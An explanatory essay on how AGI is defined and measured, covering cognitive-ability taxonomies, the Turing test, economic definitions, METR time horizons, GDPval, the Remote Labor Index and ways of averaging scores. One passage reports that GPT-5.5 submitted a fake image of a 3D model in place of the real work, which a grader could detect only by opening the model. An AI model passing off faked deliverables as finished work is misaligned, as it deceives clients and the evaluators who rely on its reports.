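One obstacle was a shortage of suitable tests. Burnell and colleagues saw the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google DeepMind opened a contest for new tests of these five abilities on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. The contest accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and offered $200,000 in prizes.

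Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won a prize for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of its two creators, describes two groups of games. In the first, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and a good player may have to change plans. Claude Haiku once spent five days of game time on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was "a critical mistake", then decided to finish the farm anyway. In the second group, the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which, and the pattern may reverse partway through.

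These failures look like the inflexibility that a test of executive functions should detect. All five people who tried the games found the battles easy, but such a small group is far from the representative sample in the protocol. zxsimon also wondered whether the models were performing as well as they could, since their scores may depend on how the instructions are worded.

Another entry, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), tested metacognition in seven models with 100 questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58, but the leaderboard includes no people, so it does not show how that compares with the human level. An opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, reports complaints that one of the four grand prizes went to an entry largely generated by AI, though a test written by AI could still be valid. The contest has produced ideas for tests, but these entries lack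 the human baselines needed to place a model on the Google DeepMind scale.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched a separate benchmark and contest on Kaggle. Rojas (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the benchmark's 544 prompts test whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. It measures reliability and does not profile the ten faculties.

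### What the lists leave out

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. A system that could explain how to change a tyre but could never do it might therefore reach 100% on their measure. The exclusion is reasonable for a definition of cognitive ability, but it makes the score a poor guide to physical work. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under generation, but give no details for touch or smell, whose importance for intelligence they consider unclear.

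Neither list has a separate entry for creativity. Burnell and colleagues argue that its usual criteria, novelty and quality, are hard to judge objectively and may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. Their list does include some of the processes behind creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues test how quickly a model can produce varied ideas, which is easier to grade than the quality of those ideas.

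Burnell and colleagues also leave out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Two assistants could have identical profiles even if only one checked with its user before deleting files. The researchers consider propensities essential for deployment decisions but want to evaluate them separately.

Some abilities that matter for machines have no direct counterpart in the CHC theory of human cognitive abilities. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tried to match its measures of AI autonomy to CHC abilities and found no direct match for coordinating with other agents or acting through a body.

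### Whether human abilities are the right list for a machine

People read by sight or touch, while a language model receives text directly, already divided into short chunks of characters called tokens. This makes reading easier for the model in one respect, because it doesn't have to pick letters out of an image. But tokens can hide individual letters, which is one reason models have struggled with spelling. GPT-4 failed the part of Hendrycks and colleagues' test that includes questions such as how many times the letter *r* occurs in "raspberry", even though it could write a good essay.

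Burnell and colleagues include text perception in their taxonomy, although they acknowledge that people have no direct equivalent. As a minimum standard, they propose that an AGI should understand a text as well as a person who sees it on a page. This is a sensible way to compare results when the inputs differ, but it doesn't settle whether a system that receives text directly also needs to see.

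Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, reserve ten points for visual processing. A blind professor would lose nearly all of these points, but few people would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence. The score is better understood as measuring how much of the usual human range of abilities a system covers. A perfect score may then be good evidence of general intelligence, but a lower score is weaker evidence of its absence.

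Hendrycks and colleagues treat processing speed as a full domain, so a model's AGI score can rise without the model learning anything. GPT-5 earned three of the domain's ten points. It was much faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic, but could earn at most one point for each, and it was slow with images, sound and computer controls. A company can run the same model on faster chips, which is impossible with a human mind. If this made GPT-5 quick enough at the remaining tasks, its AGI score would rise by up to seven points.

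For this reason Burnell and colleagues do not count speed as a faculty. They accept that it is partly cognitive, since it depends on how a system approaches a problem. Khoja and Hiscott report, for example, that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned at length about tasks that needed little thought. But speed also depends on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues would still measure it for every faculty, because a self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late is no use. Reporting speed next to each ability seems better than adding it to the total, since a buyer can then see whether a system is slow or incapable.

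A more radical objection is that human categories do not apply to language models at all. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) asks whether using CHC theory on them is a category error, and hypothesises that conventional test scores will have little relation to what the models can do. zxsimon finds it odd to attribute cognitive abilities to something that may not have a mind.

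Burnell and colleagues reply that their taxonomy concerns what a system accomplishes and makes no assumption about how. They also expect some human abilities to prove irrelevant to machines, and machines to have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser pulses. The reply is effective against the worry about minds, because one can judge whether a system plans a trip successfully without deciding whether it thinks. It is less effective against the worry about scores, because a task that indicates a broad ability in people may not indicate it in a machine.

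### Whether the scores predict anything

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes several uses of a score based on CHC theory, each requiring different evidence. "GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points for reasoning" is a description, and checking the grading is enough to confirm it. "GPT-5 reasons nearly as well as an educated adult" treats the score as a measure of an ability, which requires evidence that the tasks capture that ability in a machine. "GPT-5 could run a small project" is a prediction, which requires comparing scores with results on new tasks of that kind.

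The evidence that ability scores predict real-world performance is the weakest. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will struggle with complex interactions, but they acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate these relationships. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation, and zxsimon says the same of Turn Bench, which does not closely resemble real work and has not been shown to give stable results when the prompts change. For people, decades of research connect test scores with success at work. Until similar studies exist for AI systems, Burnell and colleagues advise anyone who deploys one to test it on the actual job as well.

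## Passing for human and doing human work

A definition can also be based on outward performance alone. A machine then qualifies if people cannot tell it from a person, or if it can do the work people do for pay. Nobody has to agree on a list of cognitive abilities, but someone still has to choose which performance to test and set the pass mark.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph. He argued that if the answer depended on how people normally use the words "machine" and "think", it would have to be found by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He instead proposed a game, now called the Turing test, because observers can agree on a game's result.

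In the usual version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. If interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Typing hides the machine's appearance and voice but leaves the interrogator free to ask about chess, poetry or anything else. The interrogator can also follow up a weak answer, which a fixed list of questions does not allow.

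Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He did not intend this as a pass mark, but some later organisers used it as one and counted a machine as successful if it fooled 30% of the judges. On a stricter reading, interrogators should do no better than chance, which puts the mark at 50%.

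### A trial with three parties

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. Each participant played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four of them as the interrogator, who saw both conversations side by side. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages.

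The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. ELIZA served as a check on the experiment, because if interrogators could not tell even it from a person, their failure to identify a better system would mean little.

All the language models received the rules of the game, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had to adopt the persona of a shy 19-year-old who was into internet culture, used slang, usually replied in fewer than five words and did not know much about the world. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

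| System | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona passed by any standard, since interrogators chose it over a real person almost three times in four. LLaMa's 45% among the students is a weaker result. It does not differ significantly from 50%, but it comes from only 108 games and is also consistent with a true rate of about 36%. If a machine passes whenever its rate is not significantly different from 50%, the test becomes easier to pass as the number of games falls.

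The result also depends on the pass mark. If fooling 30% of interrogators is enough, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed overall without a persona, though both failed with the students. The students may have been harder to fool because they could ask about local slang or where to eat lunch on campus.

### What the persona changed

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the model. Jones and Bergen see no important difference between crediting the model and crediting the people who wrote the prompt. They argue that developers could train a model to behave this way by default, and that the model is so flexible partly because a prompt can easily change its behaviour. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, but it does not help with measuring intelligence, because the persona prompt added no knowledge or reasoning skill and included instructions to hide some of what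 the model had.

Hiding ability was a sensible strategy in the imitation game, since interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators who picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something that "any AI should know" tended to be right. The experimenters also delayed the machines' messages to imitate human reading and typing. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gives a system points towards AGI for speed, but in the imitation game an instant reply would reveal the machine.

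Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a machine seems and does not directly test intelligence. It is therefore useful for judging whether a chatbot could impersonate someone in a fraud. But being chosen as the human 73% of the time does not mean that GPT-4.5 was more intelligent than the people it beat, and making the model better at mathematics could lower its score.

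### Block's objection

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a machine is intelligent. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of fixed length, and a machine stores them all. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line. The machine would pass the test, but Block compared its intelligence to a toaster's because the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand.

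The usual reply is that nobody could build this lookup machine. Even with only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that does well in open conversation must therefore work out many of its answers, so passing is evidence of more than lookup.

Block had anticipated this reply. He was attacking the idea that being intelligent means being able to behave intelligently, and a definition fails if it gives the wrong answer in any possible case, even one that will never occur. His argument succeeds against the Turing test as a definition, but the reply shows that passing the test can still be evidence of intelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the test rules out unintelligent ways of passing. Success is stronger evidence in a month of varied work, which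 no practical lookup table could handle, than on a fixed exam whose leaked questions could be stored in one.

### Coffee, college and employment

Other tests are based on actions instead of conversation. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, proposed testing whether a robot could enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, the coffee, a mug and some water, and work out which buttons to press. Goertzel proposed a robot college student that would enrol at a university, take the same classes as human students and earn a degree.

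Both tests can give strange results. A household robot trained in thousands of kitchens might pass the coffee test without being able to follow a simple story, while a program that can prove new theorems would fail it because it can't handle objects. The college test requires much more breadth, but a language model might pass many of the written exams using what it knew before term started. Its degree would be evidence of learning only if the courses taught it something new.

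Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, proposed the employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of these jobs they do acceptably measures their progress towards passing. Nilsson wanted engineers to build general systems that could be taught new jobs, but the fraction would also rise if engineers built a separate program for each job.

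### Defining AGI by economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is close to Nilsson's test with a threshold of "most". "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, hours worked or wages paid, and "humans" could mean typical workers or the best in each field. The definition does not exclude physical work, so a system that outperformed people at every desk job might still not meet it.

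Economically valuable work also changes over time. In 1800 most people worked in farming, so a fleet of driverless tractors and harvesters might have met much of the definition, though few would call that fleet a general intelligence. Automation can also move the threshold, because once machines can provide a service cheaply, its price tends to fall and people move into other jobs. To be usable, the charter's definition would need to specify a list of work and a date.

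Surveys of experts often define human-level AI by occupation, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Katja Grace and colleagues used stricter definitions when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

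In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in November 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) uses a definition of AGI that requires an AI to match most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer. He considered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI on this definition because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He points out that the definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. A hospital manager, for example, writes reports but also calms angry relatives and notices when a ward is short of staff.

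### The 100-billion-dollar threshold

The most precise economic definition came from a contract. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology, excluding AGI, so both companies had a financial interest in what counted as AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI once it had developed systems capable of generating the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

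OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but the announcement included no definition for the panel to apply. Microsoft's rights to models and products, including models developed after AGI, would run until 2032.

Accountants can measure profit, but it is a poor sign of generality. A company could earn $100 billion from one narrow product, such as a system that places advertisements or discovers drugs. A far more general system could earn nothing if its makers gave it away, or if competition pushed its price down to the cost of running it. Profit also depends on rents, wages, chip prices and taxes. If the price of electricity doubled, the same system could move further from AGI by this measure without losing any ability. The reported figure was also a total rather than an annual rate,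 so a modest system might reach it by staying on sale long enough.

The threshold made more sense as a contract term than as a theory of intelligence, since it protected investors until they had received their agreed return.

### METR's time horizon

A more informative approach is to give AI systems work and record what they can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their completion times for successful attempts. AI agents attempt each task six times.

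The longer a task takes people, the less often a model tends to succeed. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0%, to each model's results. One can write it as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for the task and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and *b* is 1. It should succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is only half an hour.

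A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long the model can run. Agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, but not necessarily on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Solving a thousand one-hour problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because the work splits easily into independent pieces.

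### Up to 27 hours

The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The new tasks were needed because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older set, which contained few tasks of that length. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on the older set, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

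The pace of improvement is better established than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not change the doubling time if it affected short and long tasks equally, but ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks.

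As with counts of correct answers, doubling the time horizon does not mean doubling the ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time can stay steady even if models improve quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

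### Software and other work

The larger limitation is that METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used rougher data to examine other fields, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model could have a horizon of a day in programming and a few minutes in another job.

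Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most paid work, with full instructions and a clear way to check the answer. The human times come from people who are new to the task, and an employee who knows the project might finish much sooner. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

In its November update, METR added tasks that require more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the way companies train models, because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises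 and is rewarded for success, works best when a computer can check the answer.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have overestimated what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for three days. It does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the companies' work differs from those tasks.

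### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 cover a much wider range of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's output with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

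Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* to test AI agents on whole freelance projects. They bought samples of past work from freelancers, mainly on the platform Upwork, and kept 240 projects in areas such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver a finished product. Three evaluators compare this product with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that the AI completes at least as well as the freelancer.

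| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Human time | About a working day on average | Median 11.5 hours, mean 28.9 hours |
| Success | An expert rates the AI's output as equal or better | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best score in autumn 2025 | 48% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
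| Score in 2026 | 83% (GPT-5.4, March) | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5, July) |

OpenAI reported the 2026 score for GDPval. The newer index scores come from the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 third with 6.3%. The comparison was uneven because Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and the others had only $50. Fable 5 also attempted just 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

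### Why the two tests disagree

In 2026, a reader might conclude from the GDPval results alone that AI could do most professional work, or from the Remote Labor Index alone that it could do very little. Both tests use realistic material and human judges, and both results could be right.

A project is harder to complete than a single task because every essential part has to work. If an agent does each of a project's ten parts acceptably 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, it completes all ten in only 11% of projects. In the 2025 trials of the index, evaluators found incomplete work in about 36% of deliveries and corrupted files in about 18%. One agent supplied an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

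Results also depend on the kind of work. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models handle well. The index has many more projects in design, sound, video and three-dimensional modelling, where an agent must look at or listen to its own work to find mistakes. In 2025, agents were already matching freelancers on some logos, sound effects, reports and interactive charts. The agents' automation rate would have been higher if the index had included more projects of those kinds and fewer floor plans. 新智元 also reported that projects that took people longer were not consistently harder for AI across the index's fields, so METR's main assumption may not extend far beyond areas like programming.

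Scores can also differ depending on who grades the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders on the index, they overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake image of a three-dimensional model, and a grader could detect the fake only by opening the model itself. GDPval's published scores rely on human experts, so AI grading does not explain its higher results, but these errors are a reason to be careful with cheap automatic versions of such tests.

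Even within the index, systems can rank differently by the number of projects they complete and by the value of those projects. In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but GPT-5's completed projects were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's were worth $858. Mazeika and colleagues also rank agents by asking which of two deliveries comes closer to satisfying the client. Unlike the automation rate, this measure can detect improvement among agents that still fail almost every project.

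Test designers disagree about which work to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) promote a rival benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* and say that choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake. They leave out government and real estate and concentrate on areas such as chip design, finance and biology, where they expect advanced AI to matter most. This approach is reasonable for helping a company decide which model to buy, but it is less suitable for measuring AGI, because a system could improve greatly in the selected fields without gaining a broader range of abilities.

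Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index covers a whole job. The index excludes work that requires talking to clients or belonging to a team, so even a score of 100% would leave much remote work untested. Epoch AI, a research group, has tried to get closer to a whole job by giving models tasks from its own office, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, none of which met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. A colleague may have to check all of a model's work to find the errors, so a score of 65% does not mean that the model could take over 65% of the jobs there.

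## Closeness to AGI and the problem of ranking systems

One AI system may finish more paid projects than another but remember less of what it was told yesterday. Which of them is closer to AGI depends on what "closer" means. Someone who calls a system closer may mean that it:

- passes more of the tasks that an AGI should pass
- has a higher average score
- has a higher weakest score
- needs less further research before it becomes an AGI.

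GPT-5's 2025 profile shows how much these meanings can differ. In the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, graders gave it 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30% of the available marks, with the zero for long-term memory storage. A hypothetical second system, Steady, scores 50% in every domain.

GPT-5 has the higher average (57 to 50), but Steady's lowest score is higher (50 to 0). The number of domains each system passes depends on the pass mark. At 60, GPT-5 passes five domains and Steady passes none. At 50, GPT-5 still passes five, but Steady passes all ten.

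The scores are a poor guide to how much research remains. Raising GPT-5's memory score from zero might take a new kind of model or a few months of engineering. Steady might be a small model that would improve at everything with more computing power, or it might have reached the limit of its design. Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was hard to predict from earlier scores, since the best score improved slowly for four years and then more than doubled within 2024.

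### When the scores give no order

Some comparisons don't depend on the meaning of "closer". One system dominates another if it scores at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the published profiles, since it scored higher in seven domains and the same in the other three. No sensible way of combining the scores could put GPT-4 ahead. Dominance requires only ordinal scales, because it depends only on the order of the scores within each domain.

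GPT-5 and Steady each lead in five domains, so neither dominates the other. Ranking them requires a further judgment about how much each ability matters. On their own, the scores give only a partial order, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked.

The more abilities a profile contains, the less often one system dominates another. If two systems were equally strong overall and their scores in each domain were independent, one would lead in all ten domains only once in 512 comparisons. Real scores are correlated, so dominance is more common, especially between an old model and a much newer one. It is rarer between the leading models of the same month, the ones people most want to rank.

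### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes classifying AI systems by performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The paper rates systems on what they can do, whether or not anyone has deployed them.

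| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | People doing small online tasks for a computer system |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
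| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The table lists narrow and general systems in separate columns, so AlphaFold does not rank as closer to AGI than ChatGPT just because it is better than any scientist at its one task. The levels also help to sort definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" fits many earlier ones, while OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, is closer to "Exceptional AGI".

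From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with the writing of people who are literate and fluent in English. This is a higher standard than that of the later Google DeepMind framework, which compares a system with a broad sample of educated adults. Most of that sample can't program, so a system could easily beat the sample's median in programming and still be worse than most programmers.

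Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks count towards generality in their levels, what proportion of them a system must master, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory. In one place they require "most" cognitive tasks, and elsewhere they expect the proportion to be very high but probably below 100%.

The proportion of tasks required for a level can change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose one system performs at the 90th percentile on 80% of tasks but worse than an unskilled person on the rest, while another performs at the 50th percentile on 95% of tasks. If the required proportion is 75%, the first is an Expert AGI and the second is only Competent. If it is 90%, the second is still Competent, but the first does not reach even the Emerging level.

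Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks, but they did not build one. Three of them, Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, later worked on the framework by Burnell and colleagues, which reports a percentile for each of ten faculties without combining them into a level. This avoids having to choose an arbitrary proportion, but the ranking of systems is again only a partial order.

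### Averages that reverse the order

An aggregation rule can rank any two systems, but different rules can produce opposite rankings. The arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten, so ten extra points in mathematics fully make up for ten lost in memory. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

geometric mean = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₁₀)^(1/10).

Under this rule, doubling a score of 10 helps as much as doubling a score of 50, so weak abilities matter more. Steady's geometric mean is 50, the same as its arithmetic mean. GPT-5's is zero because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together and one of them is zero. Researchers often avoid this by replacing zeros with a small positive number, called a floor.

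| Treatment of GPT-5's zero | GPT-5's arithmetic mean | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Left at 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Raised to 0.0001 | 57 | about 15 |
| Raised to 1 | 57 | about 39 |

Steady ranks first on the geometric mean in all three cases, but GPT-5's score ranges from zero to more than two thirds of its arithmetic mean. No test result can show which floor is right, because the graders award whole points, each worth 10% of a domain, and could not distinguish a true score of 0.0001% from one of 1%.

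The reversal also depends on a single domain, memory storage. If GPT-5 had scored 14% there, its geometric mean would have been just above 50 and it would have beaten Steady under both rules. With 30%, its arithmetic mean would have risen by only three points, to 60, but its geometric mean would have jumped to 54. A company that wanted a higher geometric mean would therefore work on its model's memory first.

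Changing the weights can also reverse the ranking by arithmetic mean. Counting memory storage three times lowers GPT-5's average to 47.5 and leaves Steady's at 50.

Which mean is better depends on how people will use the system. If a company can send mathematical work to GPT-5 and give tasks that need memory to something else, GPT-5's strengths keep their full value. A private tutor has to both explain the subject and remember what the pupil struggled with last week, and explaining well does not make up for forgetting. But the geometric mean can penalize a single severe weakness too heavily. A person with severe amnesia may reason and converse well, and few people would say they had no general intelligence.

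### A measure of coherence

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. Instead of choosing between the arithmetic and geometric means, Fourati uses a family that contains both:

*M*_p = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, *M*_p is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. As *p* falls further, it approaches the lowest score. The coherence measure is the average of *M*_p over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

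GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati calculated GPT-5's figure from an earlier version of its profile, which had an arithmetic mean of 58%. An even profile gives the same result at every value of *p*, so Steady would score 50%, more than twice GPT-5's score.

The measure assumes that every domain on the list is essential, rather than that strength in one domain can fully make up for weakness in another. It also needs a range for *p*. Fourati chose −1 to 1 because lower values push the result towards the weakest score, which is a practical reason for the limit but does not show that intelligence works that way. The coherence score also depends on the floor. Fourati's published figures match a floor of 0.0001 on the 100-point scale. On the later 57% profile, GPT-5 scores about 23% with that floor and about 36% with a floor of 1.

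The result also depends on how finely an evaluator divides the abilities. GPT-5 earned 60% for auditory processing because it was good at recognising speech and fairly good with voices, although it scored zero for rhythm, musical judgment and telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati took the geometric mean of these parts, the domain score fell to nearly zero. Fourati concludes that even 24% is optimistic. Another reading is that strict averaging rules lower the score as testing becomes more detailed, because each new subdivision is another chance to score zero.

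Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the 10 to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence because the measure and ARC-AGI-2 assess different things. GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved almost all of ARC-AGI-2, but this does not show that its abilities are almost perfectly coherent. Fourati accepts that no single number captures general intelligence and recommends publishing the ordinary average as well. Publishing both would at least show readers when a high average hides a serious weakness.

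### Putting models and tests on one scale

Another drawback of averages is that every system must take the same tests. Developers stop using old benchmarks once models master them, and the weak models of 2023 would score almost nothing on the hard benchmarks of 2026. Statistical capability indices avoid this problem by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's capability together.

The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It adapts item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

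expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks of nearly the same difficulty, about 145: ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
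|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

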